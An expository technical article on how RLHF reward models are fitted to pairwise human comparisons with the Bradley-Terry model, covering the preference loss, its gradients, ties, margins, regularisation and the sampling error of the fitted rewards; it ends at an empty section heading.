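# Reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons: the Bradley-Terry model and its estimation errors

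## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a goal written by a programmer. For language models, the judgement is usually a comparison, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many thousands of comparisons to give any prompt and response a single score, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics, connects the comparisons to the scores by turning the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other.

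OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and most leading developers followed. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as one of several methods now used to train a language model after its first training on raw text, alongside imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the main method for tasks without such a check.

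### Why people compare and do not score

A person's scores are usually noisier than the same person's comparisons, so scores are not necessarily the better data, even though in principle they contain more information. Subtracting one response's score from another's gives the comparison, but the comparison alone is not enough to recover the scores.

The experiments in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) tested whether people judge more accurately by comparing items than by giving them numbers. They used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The seven tasks included judging the areas of circles, people's ages from photographs, the pitch of piano notes and the quality of advertising tag-lines. For each task the researchers recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned them either to give numbers or to compare. They then converted the numbers into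 comparisons and counted the errors or, for the two tasks with no right answer, the disagreements between workers. Direct comparison did better in six of the seven tasks, with 6% errors against 17% for circles and 20% against 29% for piano notes. It was also faster in all seven, often by nearly half. The exception was the tag-lines, where the rate was 44% for direct comparison and 42% for numbers. This slightly weakens the case for using comparisons to judge a chatbot's prose, since rating tag-lines is the most similar of the seven tasks.

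Scores also vary because judges use the scale differently. In the aesthetic judgements that *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) analyses, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons remove much of this variation because a judge's generosity applies to both items.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that comparisons typically provide less information than scores, so they give the better estimate only when their noise is low enough to make up for that. The people who built the first RLHF systems still thought comparisons were the better choice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons of short video clips than consistent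 scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also had difficulty getting consistent scores for pieces of text, and found in tests on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

People are not fully consistent when they compare responses, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". A model of such data should therefore predict the probability that a person prefers one response, rather than a definite winner, and that probability should move towards 50% as the two responses get closer in quality.

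### The formula

The Bradley-Terry model does this with one number per response. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores, or rewards, of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0. The difference r(A) − r(B) is called the reward gap.

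Statisticians often write the model in an older form, in which each item has a positive strength p and

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

The two forms are the same once p = exp(r). Substitute, then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)):

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The reward gap between responses A and B is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that a judge prefers A. If the gap is 1.10, A has about three times the strength of B, because e^1.10 is about 3, and the model predicts that a judge prefers A with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A gap of zero gives 50%, −1.10 gives 25%, and 2.20 gives 90%.

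The Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 0 and 1.10 give the same prediction as rewards of 10 and 11.10, so a reward of 10 means nothing by itself. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing any prediction. Multiplying the rewards does change the predictions. For example, doubling a difference of 1.10 raises the predicted probability that the higher-reward response is preferred from 75% to 90%.

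The other consequence of the model is that odds multiply. If judges prefer A to B at three to one, and B to C at three to one, they must prefer A to C at nine to one. This is a substantial claim about people's preferences. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the model's formula can be derived from this multiplication rule alone. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives his derivation and more than a dozen others.

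### Two justifications

One route to the formula starts from a rule about choice. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the relative appeal of two options should not depend on what else is on offer. In symbols, if P_T(i) is the probability of choosing option i from a full set T, the probability of choosing it from a smaller set S is

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over every k in S).

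Under Luce's choice axiom, removing an option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the others. Suppose a judge who sees three responses picks A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. If C is removed, the judge must pick A with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If each option's strength p is its probability of winning in the full set, or any fixed multiple of it, then the probability of picking A over B is p_A/(p_A + p_B), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Luce had a reservation about applying the axiom to complex choices, because people tend to sort the options into groups first and then choose within a group, so the result is likely to depend on the groups. Choosing between two long answers to a hard question may well be complex in this sense.

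The other route, known as random utility, starts from noise. Imagine that a judge never perceives r(A) itself, only r(A) plus a random error, and likewise for B with a separate error, and prefers whichever noisy score comes out higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula results exactly. The Gumbel is a lopsided bell curve that describes, for many kinds of random quantity, the largest of a great number of draws. With p = exp(r) as before, the noisy score of A falls below a value x with probability exp(−p_A e^(−x)), and that of B falls below x with probability exp(−p_B e^(−x)). Response A wins if its noisy score lands at some x while B's lands anywhere below it. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second, and adding up over all x, gives

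∫ p_A e^(−x) exp(−(p_A + p_B) e^(−x)) dx = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used the same setup in 1927 with Gaussian errors, which follow the symmetric bell curve. His version replaces the logistic function with the cumulative curve of the Gaussian. Gaussian errors make sense if a judge's impression is the average of many small stimuli, and Gumbel errors if it is the strongest of them. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice, but their predictions differ at large gaps. If Thurstone's curve is scaled so that it also gives 75% at a gap of 1.10, then at a gap five times as wide the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the weaker response wins about one comparison in 245, while Thurstone's predicts about one in 2,700.

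Real judges may make mistakes more often than either model predicts. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people make careless errors at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. They therefore added a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which means the predicted probability of a preference never exceeds 95%.

Both derivations show what assumptions the formula requires, but neither is evidence about how people choose. Each also describes a single set of scores, whereas a commercial dataset pools the choices of many people.

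### From psychology and chess to language models

Thurstone wanted to measure sensations and attitudes, which cannot be measured directly. Two years after his paper, Ernst Zermelo (1929), working on the rating of chess players, published the formula now known as the Bradley-Terry model. Neither paper had much influence for a quarter of a century. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and Luce's axiom of 1959 gave it a basis in the theory of choice, which is why some authors write "Bradley-Terry-Luce". The Elo rating system in chess uses a closely related model, in which a 75% expected score corresponds, on the usual logistic scale, to a lead of about 191 points.

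*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning behaviour from preferences instead of numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues later applied the idea to deep neural networks. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games or simulated robots, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward network to the choices. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function.

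Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They had judges choose the best of four continuations of a text, and fitted the reward model using Luce's rule for four options. On a test of style, people preferred the model trained with 5,000 such choices to the original 86% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to general assistants with InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following written instructions. OpenAI used the same methods, with slight changes, to train ChatGPT.

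### Two-stage training

A policy π is the language model treated as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. For InstructGPT, that was GPT-3 after further training on answers that human contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.

In the first stage, developers collect comparisons and fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. If the only data were four comparisons of A and B, and judges preferred A in three of them, maximum likelihood would set the reward gap at 1.10. InstructGPT's comparisons covered 33,000 prompts, and about 40 contractors supplied the project's human data.

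In the second stage, the reward model takes the judges' place. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over prompts x and over responses y drawn from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here the divergence is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The number β scales the penalty. With β = 0.1, a response that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under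 the reference policy has 0.1 × log 20, about 0.30, subtracted from its reward.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep some variety in the policy's output and to stop the policy from producing kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are no longer valid. In their style tasks, they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The InstructGPT team added another term that rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because preference training had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

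Developers use a reward model mainly to save human effort. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward reduced the number people had to make roughly a thousandfold. Kaufmann and colleagues add that developers can test a reward model by itself before relying on it. They can also skip the reward model and fit the policy itself to the comparisons. This is called direct training, and its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO).

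In two-stage training, the policy gets information about people's preferences only through the reward model, which can be wrong for three reasons. First, there may be too few comparisons, which leaves sampling error even when every assumption holds. Second, people's choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula under any set of scores. Third, the formula may hold for some true reward r*, but the family of networks that the developers chose may contain no function that matches r*. The second and third problems are both forms of misspecification, and collecting more comparisons does not remove either.

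## The preference loss and how a reward model is fitted

### From likelihood to loss

To fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, developers need the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to all the recorded choices together. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for "winner") and the rejected response y_l (l for "loser"). Write r(x, y) for the network's reward and Δ for the reward gap r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). The probability of one recorded choice is then σ(Δ). If judges' errors are independent from one comparison to the next, the probability of n choices is the product

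σ(Δ_1) × σ(Δ_2) × … × σ(Δ_n).

The parameters that maximise this product also maximise its logarithm, which is a sum and much easier to handle. Reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, and dividing by n gives an average:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x_i, y_w,i) − r(x_i, y_l,i)).

The preference loss for a single comparison is −log σ(Δ), or equivalently log(1 + e^(−Δ)). Both forms appear in papers and code.

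Lambert points out that maximising the average probability of the recorded choices would be a different objective from minimising the average loss. Suppose one reward model gives two recorded choices probabilities of 99% and 1%, while another gives both 50%. Their average probabilities are equal, but the average loss is 2.31 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, because the logarithm gives confident mistakes a very large loss.

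### The gradient

Training changes the network's parameters θ in small steps that lower the loss. The derivative of log(1 + e^(−Δ)) with respect to the gap is

−e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = −1 / (1 + e^Δ) = −σ(−Δ).

Since σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), this is minus the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong answer, meaning the choice that the judge did not make. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the parameters:

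∇L = −σ(−Δ) · (∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l)).

Each step widens the gap in favour of the preferred response, and the probability of the wrong answer is the weight on that comparison.

| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| −1.10 | 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

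When judges disagree about a pair, the gap Δ settles where the upward and downward weights balance. If three judges prefer A to B and one prefers B, the three comparisons push the gap up with a total weight of 3(1 − σ(Δ)), and the fourth pushes it down with a weight of σ(Δ). These weights are equal when σ(Δ) = 3/4, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is about 1.10.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

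The problem is simplest when the features the network computes for each response stay fixed. Suppose each prompt and response together have a list of d features, φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The reward gap is then θ · z, where z = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l), and the loss for one comparison is log(1 + exp(−θ · z)). As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, this is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to feature differences. The regression has no constant term because swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the gap.

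The loss in this case is convex, which means that any minimum gradient descent reaches is a global one. To see this, take the matrix of second derivatives for one comparison,

H = σ(θ · z) (1 − σ(θ · z)) z zᵀ.

Along any direction v, the curvature is vᵀHv = σ(θ · z)(1 − σ(θ · z))(v · z)², which is never negative. If v · z = 0 for every comparison in the dataset, the curvature is zero, moving θ along v does not change the loss, and the data cannot determine that part of θ. The factor σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 for an evenly matched comparison and 0.09 for one that the favourite wins 90% of the time. Lopsided comparisons therefore determine the rewards less precisely, which affects the error rates that statisticians derive for the fit.

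Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove their main results for fixed features, taken from a language model with its last layer removed. Developers usually train all the layers, so the features change during training. The loss is still convex in the reward gaps, but the gaps are no longer linear in the parameters, so gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to reach the best fit.

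### The network

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers called a hidden state at each token. This list has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. The model's output layer converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace this layer with a scalar head, which uses weights w and a bias b to convert a hidden state h into one number, w · h + b. They use the number at the last token of the response as the reward because these models process text from left to right, so only the last hidden state can reflect the whole response.

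The network therefore starts with what the language model has learned about text, and only the head is new. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers started from a model they had already trained to imitate human-written summaries. They drew the head's weights at random from a normal distribution with variance 1/(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden state. The results depended on these values and on the order of the training data, so the researchers trained between three and ten versions and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

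The starting model mattered less for InstructGPT. Its 6-billion-parameter reward model began as a GPT-3 model further trained on public language tasks, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports similar results from starting with plain GPT-3 or with the model trained on contractors' answers. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, and using it for reinforcement learning would have required much more computing power. The team therefore used the 6-billion-parameter model for policies of every size.

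Reward models overfit quickly. The InstructGPT team found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% had little effect, but going through the data more than once soon worsened the loss on held-out comparisons. According to Lambert, one pass, or epoch, is the most common choice. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a large dataset of judgements by AI models, also trained its 13-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch, with 512 pairs in each batch.

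### Rankings of several responses

InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, from 6 for four responses to 36 for nine. The team first shuffled these pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. Each response appeared in K − 1 pairs, so it could contribute to up to eight separate updates per epoch.

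The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

L(prompt) = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where the sum covers every pair in the ranking. The network now scores each response once and reuses the score in all its pairs, which saves computation. The division also stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the loss. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons.

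Splitting a ranking this way treats its pairs as if different judges had made each choice separately. The Plackett-Luce model instead gives a probability to the ranking as a whole by applying Luce's rule repeatedly. The judge picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(ranking) = ∏ exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + exp(r_(k+1)) + … + exp(r_K)),

where r_k is the reward of the response in place k. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

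The two methods give different probabilities even for three responses. Let A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1. The Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking A, B, C is 3/6 × 2/3, or 33%. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 3/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 30%. The pairwise products for all six possible rankings add up to only 80%. The other 20% is the probability of cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking cannot contain. For the same reason, the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses contain much less information than 36 independent comparisons. Nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings, while 36 independent comparisons have about 69 billion possible outcomes.

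If people rank according to the Plackett-Luce model, each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the average pairwise loss is still lowest at the true rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pairwise method and the full ranking likelihood both converge to the true parameters, and that with enough data the full ranking likelihood gives estimates with less random variation. The Starling models, early open models trained with RLHF, used the ranking likelihood.

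### Only gaps within a prompt are identified

Since the loss depends only on reward gaps, adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone to every reward changes neither the loss nor its gradient. The simplest case is the constant b in the scalar head, which cancels from every gap, so training on the preference loss never changes it.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. A trained network still gives both responses scores, but any offset between the prompts comes from its starting parameters and the way it generalises. If a coding answer scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the gap may not reflect any difference in quality. Comparing responses to different prompts would determine the offset. Zhu and colleagues note that their theory extends to such comparisons, but standard preference datasets do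 not contain them.

Developers usually fix the overall level of the rewards after training. The InstructGPT team shifted all rewards by one constant so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did the same with human-written reference summaries. This shift does not remove offsets between prompts. Those offsets don't change which policy is best in two-stage training, because adding c(x) to the reward changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. They can cause problems if a developer uses one score threshold to select responses across many prompts.

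### When one response always wins

The loss has no minimum if A beats B in every comparison. Each comparison contributes log(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is A's reward minus B's, and this term keeps falling towards zero as Δ grows but never reaches it. Maximum likelihood therefore sets the gap at infinity, even if there is only one comparison. The same happens if the responses to a prompt fall into two groups, with at least one comparison between them, and the first group wins every such comparison. Raising all the first group's rewards by the same amount then always lowers the loss.

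As Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, each pair in current open RLHF datasets usually has only one judgement. A pair that judges would split 60 to 40 therefore looks like a clear win for one response. Estimating the real split to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, could take up to 97 judgements of that pair. A reward model that treats similar pairs alike can average over their single judgements and recover something close to 60%. A network flexible enough to fit every pair separately can instead keep lowering the loss by making all its predictions more certain.

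Early stopping works because the reward gap grows more slowly as it widens. The weight in the gradient is 0.7% at a gap of 5 and 0.005% at a gap of 10. If training adjusts the two rewards directly at a constant rate, a large gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as much training adds only about 2.3 to the gap. But the gap then depends on when training stopped as well as on the evidence. This matters in the second stage, where the policy's objective balances reward against a KL penalty of fixed strength. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty.

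Regularisation gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap. For example, we can add a penalty of 0.05Δ² to the total loss for a pair. After one win, the loss is then smallest where σ(−Δ) = 0.1Δ, at a gap of about 1.63, which gives a predicted probability of 84%. After ten wins out of ten, the gap is 3.36 and the probability is 97%, so the predicted probability rises with more evidence, as it should.

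Researchers have used several versions of this idea:

- *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which scores a language model's moral arguments by having them compete in a tournament, adds a prior that pulls each score towards a neutral value. This keeps the scores finite for arguments that win or lose every match.
- Zhu and colleagues put an upper limit on the size of the parameters.
- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the reward model's own loss and proves that the best predicted probability then lies strictly between 0 and 1.
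- *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) replaces the recorded choices with soft labels, which are probabilities instead of certain wins, and updates them during training. Its analysis finds that the rewards of responses with enough comparisons still converge to the truth if the labels and the rewards change at very different speeds.

If the less popular response happened to win the only comparison, regularisation keeps the reward gap finite, which makes the reward model less confident in the wrong order but does not correct it.

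### Ties and rated margins

Judges often find two responses equally good. The InstructGPT team encouraged contractors to record ties but dropped them before training the reward model. Dropping ties discards evidence that two responses are close in quality, evidence that is missing from a dataset where each pair's wins all go to one response.

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. With strengths p and a tie parameter ν greater than 1, their formula is

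P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + ν p_B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − log ν).

The probability of a tie is one minus the two responses' chances of winning. If ν = 2 and the responses are equally strong, each wins a third of the time and they tie the remaining third. As the gap in strength grows, the probability of a tie falls towards zero, so a recorded tie pulls the two rewards together.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied a model with ties to preference data for language models and reported benefits, but had no dataset in which people had marked the ties. *SoliReward* (2025) tested the idea on reward models for generated video. Adding ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy, but the video generator trained against it did better. The paper suggests that the standard loss spreads out the scores even among good videos, so a few outliers with very high scores have too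 much influence on the generator's training. Accuracy doesn't reflect this problem because it measures only which response scores higher.

Some datasets also record how much better the preferred response is. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and subtracted a margin m from the gap, with larger margins for stronger preferences:

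−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m).

A comparison with a reward gap of 1.10 has a weight of 0.25 in the gradient without a margin and 0.50 with a margin of 1.10, so adding the margin makes training push the two rewards further apart. *UltraFeedback* set the margin to the difference between the two responses' annotated scores, rescaled to at most 1, and used zero for datasets that recorded only which response was preferred.

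The margin resembles log ν in the Rao-Kupper formula, but the loss has no probability of ties to account for the shift, so the fitted gap no longer equals the log-odds of a preference. Suppose judges prefer A three times in four and every judgement has a margin of 1. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 1.78, although the log-odds are 1.10, and converting that gap into a probability would give 86% instead of 75%. In Meta's tests, the margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear winner but similarly pushed scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more strongly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the term after finding that it helped less as the amount of data increased. According to Lambert, no modification of the standard loss has become accepted best practice.

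Soft labels are a simpler way to use graded judgements. If a share q of judges prefers A, the loss becomes −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ), where Δ is A's reward minus B's. The loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = q, so the fitted gap Δ is still the log-odds that A is preferred, and it stays finite unless q is 0 or 1. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that used collected preference probabilities in this way.

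### Representation distance in the gradient

The weight σ(−Δ) is only one factor in the size of a training step. The other is ∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l), which depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied this second factor. For the scalar head, the length of the gradient is exactly

σ(−Δ) · ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where h_w and h_l are the final hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. For the rest of the network, they derive only an upper limit of the same form, which relies on an assumption about smoothness. They therefore also measured the gradients. Among pairs with nearly the same reward gap, the gradient grew steadily with the distance between the hidden states.

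As a result, a pair can have little influence on training even when the reward model ranks it wrongly. If one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, the two texts look very different, so their hidden states are far apart and the update is large. If two programs are almost identical but one contains a fatal bug, judges may be just as sure which is better, but the hidden states are close together and the update is small. On RewardBench, a test of reward models with several categories of comparison, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between hidden states and the smallest gradients.

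The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / (‖h_w − h_l‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats this factor as a fixed number, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing the distance itself. Xie and colleagues tested the correction on two small language models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent, with the standard loss first and NormBT second.

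| Starting model | Training data | All categories | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Unified-Feedback | 72.25 → 73.57 | 75.41 → 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Unified-Feedback | 75.24 → 76.96 | 71.70 → 76.93 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Skywork | 78.63 → 80.12 | 77.46 → 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Skywork | 80.31 → 81.48 | 67.05 → 74.60 |

Accuracy rose by about 5 points on average in reasoning, the category where the analysis predicted a gain. The overall gains of 1.2 to 1.7 points are less convincing, since random seeds and data order can also affect a reward model's accuracy. Some other categories got slightly worse. For Llama trained on Skywork, accuracy on chat fell from 86.03% to 83.80%. On three harder benchmarks, which the researchers tried with one pair of reward models, the gains were 0.5, 1.1 and 4.1 points. Without the correction's running average,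 overall accuracy for Gemma on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.78%, well below its accuracy with the standard loss. In the same experiments, including a rated margin in the loss lowered overall accuracy by about one point for both language models.

The effect of distance, which Xie and colleagues call a bias, is part of the correct gradient of the likelihood. In logistic regression, a large feature difference should have more influence because it gives more information about the parameters. If the features are fixed and the Bradley-Terry model holds for some choice of θ, reweighting pairs by distance gives the same estimate in the limit of unlimited data, but with more random error when data is finite. Reweighting can still help for two reasons. Training for a single epoch may end before the network has learned from pairs with small gradients. Also, a network that cannot fit all the preferences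 must make some errors, and reweighting moves some of them from similar pairs to dissimilar ones.

Giving more weight to pairs with small predicted reward gaps helps only when the reward model fails to detect a clear error, such as a bug in one of two nearly identical programs. The gap alone can't distinguish these pairs from close calls. Many small-gap pairs are probably close calls with unreliable labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each, and its verdicts were unanimous for fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, compared with more than half in the fifth with the largest. They also trained a first reward model, discarded the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps and trained again, which improved the final policy in their tests. Meta removed pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward model. *Learning to summarize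 from human feedback*, however, found that labels judges gave with low confidence were still worth keeping. They were less useful than confident labels, but the reward model was more accurate with them than without them.

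## Theory: the error left by a limited number of comparisons

### One pair compared many times

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true and the family of reward models contains r*, sampling error is the only error left in the fit. The simplest case is one pair of responses that judges compare 100 times. If response A wins 75 times, the fitted reward gap is log(75/25), or 1.10. If it wins 99 times, the gap is log(99/1), or 4.60. Another 100 judgements of the same pair would give a slightly different gap, and the standard error measures how much the result typically varies:

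standard error = 1 / √(n p(1 − p)),

where n is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that A wins. With the observed shares in place of p, the standard error is 0.23 for the 75–25 result and 1.0 for the 99–1 result.

The factor p(1 − p) sets the curvature of the preference loss. Statisticians call it the information that one comparison gives about the gap. It is 0.1875 when A wins 75% of the time and 0.0099 when A wins 99% of the time. Judges would therefore need about 1,900 comparisons to estimate the gap at a 99% win rate as precisely as 100 comparisons allow at 75%.

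A 99–1 result gives a more precise estimate of the probability than a 75–25 result, but a less precise estimate of the gap, because the logarithm of the odds changes very quickly near 100%. The standard error of p is 4.3 percentage points at 75% and 1.0 point at 99%. If one judgement changes and 75–25 becomes 74–26, the fitted gap falls from 1.10 to 1.05. If 99–1 becomes 98–2, the gap falls from 4.60 to 3.89, and if 99–1 becomes 100–0, it becomes infinite. A rough 95% interval for the 99–1 pair runs from odds of 14 to 1 up to odds of 710 to 1. For large gaps, p(1 − p) is close to e^(−gap), so the number of comparisons needed for a given precision grows exponentially with the gap.

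### Why the comparisons must be connected

A reward model also has to predict gaps between responses that nobody compared. If judges compared A with B and B with C, the estimated gap between A and C is the sum of the two fitted gaps, and the variances of their errors add. With 100 comparisons of each pair and evenly matched responses, each fitted gap has a standard error of 0.20, and their sum has a standard error of 0.28.

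The Bradley-Terry fit has a single finite solution exactly when a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. L. R. Ford found this condition in 1957, and *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains it. Suppose A beats B once and B beats C once. No chain of wins leads from C back to A, so the fitted gaps are infinite. If C then beats A once, the condition holds and all three get the same reward. If the items fall into two groups that nobody compared with each other, the data give no basis for rating an item in one group against an item in the other.

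Even when comparisons connect all the items, the estimates can be poor if the chains of comparisons between items are long or few. Suppose judges make 10,000 comparisons among 101 evenly matched items. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, each of the 100 links gets 100 comparisons, and the estimated score gap between the two end items has a standard error of 2.0. If they instead compare one central item 100 times with each of the others, the estimated gap between any two of those others has a standard error of 0.28, because only two links separate them.

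*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves a general version of this result. Its main tool is the graph Laplacian, a matrix L that records how often judges compared each pair. For any list of rewards v, vᵀLv is the average squared reward gap over the recorded comparisons. If the items fall into two unconnected groups, raising every reward in one group leaves all the recorded gaps unchanged, so λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, is zero. λ₂ is small when only a few comparisons link two large groups. The total squared error of the maximum likelihood fit for d items is at most proportional to d/(λ₂n). This bound gives the following worst-case error rates, leaving out constants.

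| Which pairs judges compare | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Every pair | d²/n |
| One central item with each of the others | d²/n |
| Neighbours in a chain | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Every pair within each half, plus one pair between the halves | between d³/n and d⁴/n |

In simulations with Thurstone's version of the model, the errors were also lowest for the first two designs and highest for the last two. The proof needs an upper limit on the size of the rewards. Without one, the worst-case error is infinite for any design, because extremely lopsided comparisons contain almost no information.

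Preference data for language models are very poorly connected. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The Arena data covered 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses have N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate rewards takes at least on the order of N log N. Rankings like those collected for InstructGPT connect several responses to the same prompt, but they don't connect responses to different prompts.

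Reward models can still learn from such data because they use the same parameters to score every response. In the linear case, these parameters are the weights θ, and every comparison helps estimate them. A comparison of two poems can therefore affect the predicted gap in reward between two emails if both pairs differ in some of the same features. The number of unknowns is the number of features, d, however many responses the dataset contains.

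### The error bound for linear rewards

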